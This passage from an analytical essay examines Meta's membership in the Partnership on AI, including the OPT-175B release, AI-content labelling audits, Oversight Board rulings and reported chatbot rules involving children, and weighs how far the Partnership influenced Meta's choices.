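Many nonprofits joined because they wanted to reach the people who build AI. In Nextgov's *A Massive AI Partnership Is Tapping Civil Rights and Economic Experts* (2017), Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, one of the Partnership's first nonprofit directors, said that at its best it put human rights and civil liberties "on the agenda" of data scientists. Gregory, in *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, hoped to bring marginalised people into the development of AI. He later credited the Partnership with helping his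 group and others prepare for malicious synthetic media, in Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). *Regulating Reality* (2025) reports that many civil society partners seek to work with industry because it improves the technical quality of their work.

Membership didn't stop these groups from campaigning for laws, either. VentureBeat noted that the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had all led or supported bans on facial recognition while they were partners. This is good evidence that joining doesn't silence critics, but weaker evidence about how much sway nonprofits would have where their positions conflicted with the companies' business, a question that Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* raised in May 2017.

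The best evidence of the Partnership's independence is its opposition to PATTERN, a tool that the US government used to predict whether a federal prisoner would be arrested again after release. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through prisons, Attorney General William Barr told officials to consider PATTERN scores when choosing which prisoners to move to home confinement. Those who scored above the minimum risk level would not get priority.

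Partnership on AI staff objected in *Why PATTERN Should Not Be Used* that the tool's developers hadn't designed or tested it for this purpose. The tool treated rearrest for minor offences as a danger to the public and ignored illnesses that made Covid-19 more dangerous. An earlier version had given the minimum score to 7% of Black men and 30% of white men, according to Partnership on AI's *Taking a Stand Against AI Misuse*.

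Staff had publicly told a sitting attorney general to stop using a particular system, which went further than issuing principles. But PATTERN was a government tool that no founding company sold, so Facebook and the other founders lost nothing when staff opposed it. Other groups objected too. ACLU's *Coalition letter on the use of the PATTERN risk assessment* (2020) records that on 6 April civil rights groups asked Barr to withdraw his memo. The Partnership's staff also noted that their paper did not reflect the views of any particular member, which protected their independence but means that Facebook can't claim the position as its own.

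The Partnership took no position on facial recognition, which would have been a harder test because Amazon and Microsoft sold it and Facebook used it on its users' photos. Lyons also told VentureBeat that the Partnership had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A week earlier, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that four of the Partnership's founding companies, including Facebook, were monopolies. Lyons said the Partnership chose subjects by likely impact, which may be true, but one would expect the same choices if staff or directors preferred to avoid the founders' own businesses.

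### Who else left

Access Now is the only nonprofit known to have resigned in public protest. Data & Society (2017) listed Human Rights Watch among the new partners, but the Partnership's own list no longer included it by January 2020. Amnesty International, the British think tank Doteveryone, and the international trade union federation UNI Global Union also disappeared from the list between then and February 2021. EFF was still listed in February 2021 but not in 2025. None of these five seems to have published a complaint about the Partnership when it left.

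Their silence isn't evidence of protest, since organisations also close, change their priorities or stop attending. Christina Colclough, who worked at UNI Global Union, praised the Partnership's "invaluable spaces" in the January 2020 report and joined the Partnership's board in 2025. EFF has also shown that it will explain a departure when it wants to. It publicly withdrew from the Global Network Initiative, the founders' model for the Partnership, because it had lost confidence that the companies there could speak freely about their security systems.

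Companies left at a higher rate than nonprofits. Seven of the 23 for-profit partners in January 2020 were gone from the list a year later, compared with four of the 50 nonprofits. One was Baidu, the Chinese search company, which cited high membership fees and its own finances, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*.

Access Now's resignation clearly didn't start a general walkout by nonprofits. Allowing for a few name changes, 44 of the 50 nonprofits on the Partnership on AI's January 2020 list also appear on its 2025 list. They include the ACLU, WITNESS, the free expression group Article 19, and two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, AI Now and Data & Society. Remaining on a list takes little effort, so this doesn't prove that they have much influence over Meta or any other company.

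## Meta's use of the Partnership's guidance, and its other choices, 2021 to 2026

Whether Meta ever did something because the Partnership advised it is a better test of its membership than whether it was listed as a member. The two best candidates are its release of a large language model in 2022 and its labels for AI-made images in 2024. Meta publicly connected both with the Partnership, but it also had other reasons for them, so the Partnership's influence is hard to isolate.

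### The release of OPT-175B

In May 2021 the Partnership published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which makes six recommendations for handling AI research that might be misused. Researchers should disclose more in their papers and routinely discuss the consequences of their work. Research managers should review those consequences earlier and commend staff who spot harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

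The most specific advice is for individual researchers, who should report how much a paper contributes, why they did the work, what might follow from it, and how much computing power they used.

On 3 May 2022, Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that it had built to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Few laboratories then gave outsiders full access to models of that size. Meta offered the model to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence, and published its code and the engineers' daily logbook of the training. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) wrote that they were doing this "following the recommendations for individual researchers" from the Partnership, whose name they got slightly wrong, along with guidance from the US standards agency NIST.

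Meta's researchers followed the advice on computing power unusually well. They reported using 992 graphics processors and restarting training by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. They estimated the model's carbon emissions at 75 tons, roughly double that with experiments and downtime.

Their treatment of consequences was more mixed. They tested the model for bias and toxicity and reported that it was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, and that it showed more stereotypical bias than GPT-3 in most categories of one test. They concluded that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment". But they had chosen not to apply known methods for reducing these problems, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3, and they wrote little about who might misuse the model or how.

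The Partnership's guidance probably influenced what Meta documented. Susan Zhang, one of the lead researchers, said in Partnership on AI's *Recommendations in Practice* that researchers often can't follow best practice because nobody has established it yet, and that her team was fortunate to have the Partnership's advice. The post is promotional, but her explanation is plausible and fits the paper.

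The guidance probably didn't cause the release itself. The three items that researchers should report don't include the model, and Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) presents the release as in line with the company's own "commitment to open science". The Partnership had also consulted Meta while preparing the white paper, so Meta was partly following advice it had helped shape. Joelle Pineau, who advised the OPT team on responsible conduct, joined the Partnership's board five months after the release.

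In its tenth-anniversary timeline, the Partnership on AI writes that Google DeepMind "adopts" its recommendations on hiring people to prepare data, while Meta "cites" its publication norms. That careful wording seems about right for Meta.

### The synthetic media framework

In February 2023 the Partnership published *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a framework of voluntary practices for those who build synthetic media tools, those who create synthetic media and those who distribute it. Meta is at least a builder and a distributor.

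The framework distinguishes direct from indirect disclosure. Direct disclosure is visible to the viewer, such as a label. Indirect disclosure is embedded in the file, such as a hidden watermark or metadata recording that an AI tool made the image. Under the framework, builders should make their best efforts to embed indirect disclosure, and platforms should label other people's synthetic content when they "confidently detect" it. Platforms should also look for harmful synthetic media using technical methods, user reports and staff, and respond promptly by labelling it, showing it to fewer people or removing it.

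The Partnership doesn't audit or certify anyone under the framework. Its staff compare the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws" on the website *PAI's Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*. Supporters agree to take part in meetings and publish a case study on how they applied the framework.

Partnership on AI's *Industry leaders launch framework for responsible use of AI-generated media* lists ten launch supporters, including OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and WITNESS, but not Meta. Meta joined in June 2023 with Microsoft. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company would help develop the practices into "a nuanced approach to educating people about generated media". Axios' *Meta and Microsoft join AI standards group on "synthetic media"* (2023) was more sceptical, commenting that technology companies usually form such groups to head off formal regulation.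 It added that most of the companies involved were embracing regulation, but were also using the time before lawmakers acted to promote their own ideas.

Meta had a practical reason to cooperate. A platform can recognise an AI-made image much more easily if the company whose tool made it has embedded a signal, and this works only if companies agree on the signal. In *Building Generative AI Features Responsibly* (2023), Meta promised visible markers on images from its own tools. It also wrote that the industry had no common labelling standards, and that it was working through forums like the Partnership in the hope of developing them.

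The Partnership may have mattered more here as a place for its members to meet than as a source of advice. It says the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) grew out of conversations among the Partnership's members in 2019. The coalition sets a leading technical standard for recording where a file came from, and Meta now sits on its steering committee.

Partnership on AI (2024) released Meta's case study with four others in November 2024. According to the summary in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024. It then found that the label was appearing on content with only minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" to cover content that people had made or edited with AI.

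This is a real change in a product with billions of users and is consistent with the framework, but the evidence points to other causes. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* connects the labels with its Oversight Board, which had considered an altered video of President Biden and recommended labelling misleading media instead of removing it. Meta agreed to all three of the Board's recommendations in that case, according to the Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Users' complaints then led to the new wording. The Partnership's framework may have helped Meta's staff think the problem through, but the case study looks mostly like a report on decisions Meta had made for other reasons.

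The new label, "AI info", is less likely to insult a photographer who has removed a speck of dust, but it also tells viewers less about a picture that is entirely fake. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content*, which draws on the case studies without naming the platforms, reports that some users suggested entirely different labels for AI-edited and AI-created content. Meta instead put both under one label.

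Meta also influenced the Partnership. Meta argued in its case study that AI would soon be embedded in much of what people see online. The Partnership's *Towards Responsible AI Content* quoted this argument in support of its first recommendation to policymakers, to define more precisely which uses of AI are significant enough to need a label. The advice is sensible, since a label on everything would be useless, but it also suits Meta, which would rather not label everything.

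The framework originally called for a case study every year. Meta appears to have supplied one, and Partnership on AI described the cases it published in 2025 as the final round.

### Whether the labels appeared

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested how well five platforms label AI-made content by posting 516 AI-made images and videos on them. In its audit, published in October 2025, Indicator reported that the platforms correctly labelled 169 of the posts, and that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

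A second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, found that Instagram labelled 15 of 105 synthetic images, or about 14%. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram was the only platform that hadn't improved since October. One journalist made and posted the test content, so these figures aren't good estimates of how often labels appear across a whole platform. The results are still good evidence that labelling falls far short of what was promised, particularly since the journalist used well-known tools and made no apparent effort to hide where the images came from.

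The comparison also suggests that a company's support for the framework does little to determine how its platforms rank. Google, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, all support it, yet their platforms ranged from the top of the table to the bottom.

Indicator found that Meta didn't seem to be adding the C2PA coalition's metadata to images and videos from its meta.ai website, despite having a seat on the coalition's steering committee. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* explains that Meta AI uses a different kind of metadata, maintained by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Instagram recognised some of the images with this metadata, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't. In 2023, Meta had hoped to resolve this sort of mismatch through the Partnership.

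For example, on 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings that it said showed the Israeli city of Haifa. The video got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), six users reported it a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems never sent it to a human reviewer. Software placed it in a queue for outside fact-checkers, who did not review it.

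Meta couldn't have labelled the video automatically, because its system could only label still images. For video and audio, it relied on users to disclose that they had used AI, which people trying to deceive others won't do. Only Meta's policy staff could apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label. They reviewed the video after the Board had taken the case, and decided that too much time had passed for a label to matter.

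The Board ruled in March 2026 that Meta should have applied the label, and told it to meet its public commitments. The Board didn't mention the Partnership's framework in its main findings. Judged against that framework, Meta arguably kept to the practice of labelling what it "confidently" detects, because it detected nothing. It fell well short on the practice of using reports from users to find harmful material, since nine reports should have been enough for someone to look.

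WITNESS, which supported the framework at its launch, responded that the decision confirmed its long-standing warnings and that Meta now had to act. Two months later, the Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* said that technology companies' engagement-driven business model helps sustain deceptive wartime content. This echoes the pre-2021 complaint about Facebook's ranking systems.

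Meta has cited the Partnership when explaining itself to lawmakers. In an undated statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Neil Potts of Meta wrote that platforms can't automatically detect all photorealistic AI content, and that Meta was working through the Partnership on additional ways to address the problem. Critics had predicted in 2019 that companies would cite their membership to fend off regulation. Potts cited Meta's membership as one of several measures but didn't use it to argue against a law.

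### The responsible AI team, the EU code and the chatbot rules

Critics have set three other decisions against the tenets. Nobody has shown that the Partnership influenced any of them.

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up its responsible AI team, which Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had once led. Most of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta confirmed the change and said that it would bring the staff closer to the development of its core products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

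A reorganisation doesn't clearly breach the relevant tenet, which is about keeping researchers and engineers socially responsible. Meta's explanation also has some merit. The old team's main weakness was that product teams could ignore its tools, and people inside a product group may find it easier to change a product. They may also find it harder to object to a product, because they report to the managers whose launch they would be delaying. It's unclear which effect was larger.

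In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Partnership had contributed to the drafting. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe.

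No tenet requires a member to sign a code. The closest is the fourth, which states a belief in accountability, and a company can hold that belief while disliking a particular document. Meta also remained subject to the Act itself. Its refusal shows more about the Partnership's limits. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which had founded the Partnership with Facebook, all signed. After a decade of shared membership, the founders still had no shared position on how far developers should bind themselves, and contributing to the code gave the Partnership no power to make its partners sign.

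In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set rules for what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

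Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which prohibited content that sexualises children. This explanation is hard to accept in full because several departments had approved the text.

Of all Meta's decisions in these years, this one conflicts most plainly with the tenets. Members promise to respect the interests of everyone AI may affect and to promote technologies that do no harm, and children are the clearest case of people whose interests a company should protect. The synthetic media framework lists "exploiting or manipulating children" as a harm, but it mainly covers images, audio and video. The Partnership began work on AI and human connection, which is closer to the subject, in 2025, when Meta's chatbots were already in wide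 use.

### Meta's membership in 2026

Meta was still citing its work with the Partnership in the summer of 2026. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) announced that the company would sign a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, and named the Partnership and C2PA as forums where it was working on the problem.

So Meta accepts some voluntary codes. It turned down one with new duties for model developers, and a year later accepted one on labelling, which it had been doing inconsistently since 2024. Reinisch also warned against overwhelming people with different labels and burdening companies with more regulatory complexity. By then, several governments, including the EU's and California's, had approved rules on AI labels or were about to bring them into effect. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that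 its audit showed that companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". If Instagram's labels improve after 2026, it will be hard to tell whether the code, the law or the Partnership caused the improvement.

The Partnership's planned public hub, the Global AI Progress Hub, and its yearly report could make such questions easier to answer. The Partnership will organise the hub around its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031 and open it to partners first and others later. A working group from inside and outside the partner network will guide the report's method.

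In July 2026 the Partnership on AI still described the hub and the report as forthcoming, and Meta doesn't seem to have announced a contribution to either. The report will evaluate the actions in the hub, so a failure that a company leaves out of the hub could also be missing from the report. The failure over the Haifa video, for example, became known because a user appealed to the Oversight Board. A useful first entry from Meta would be the share of AI-made images and videos that Instagram labels, which outsiders have so far had to estimate by posting their own fakes.
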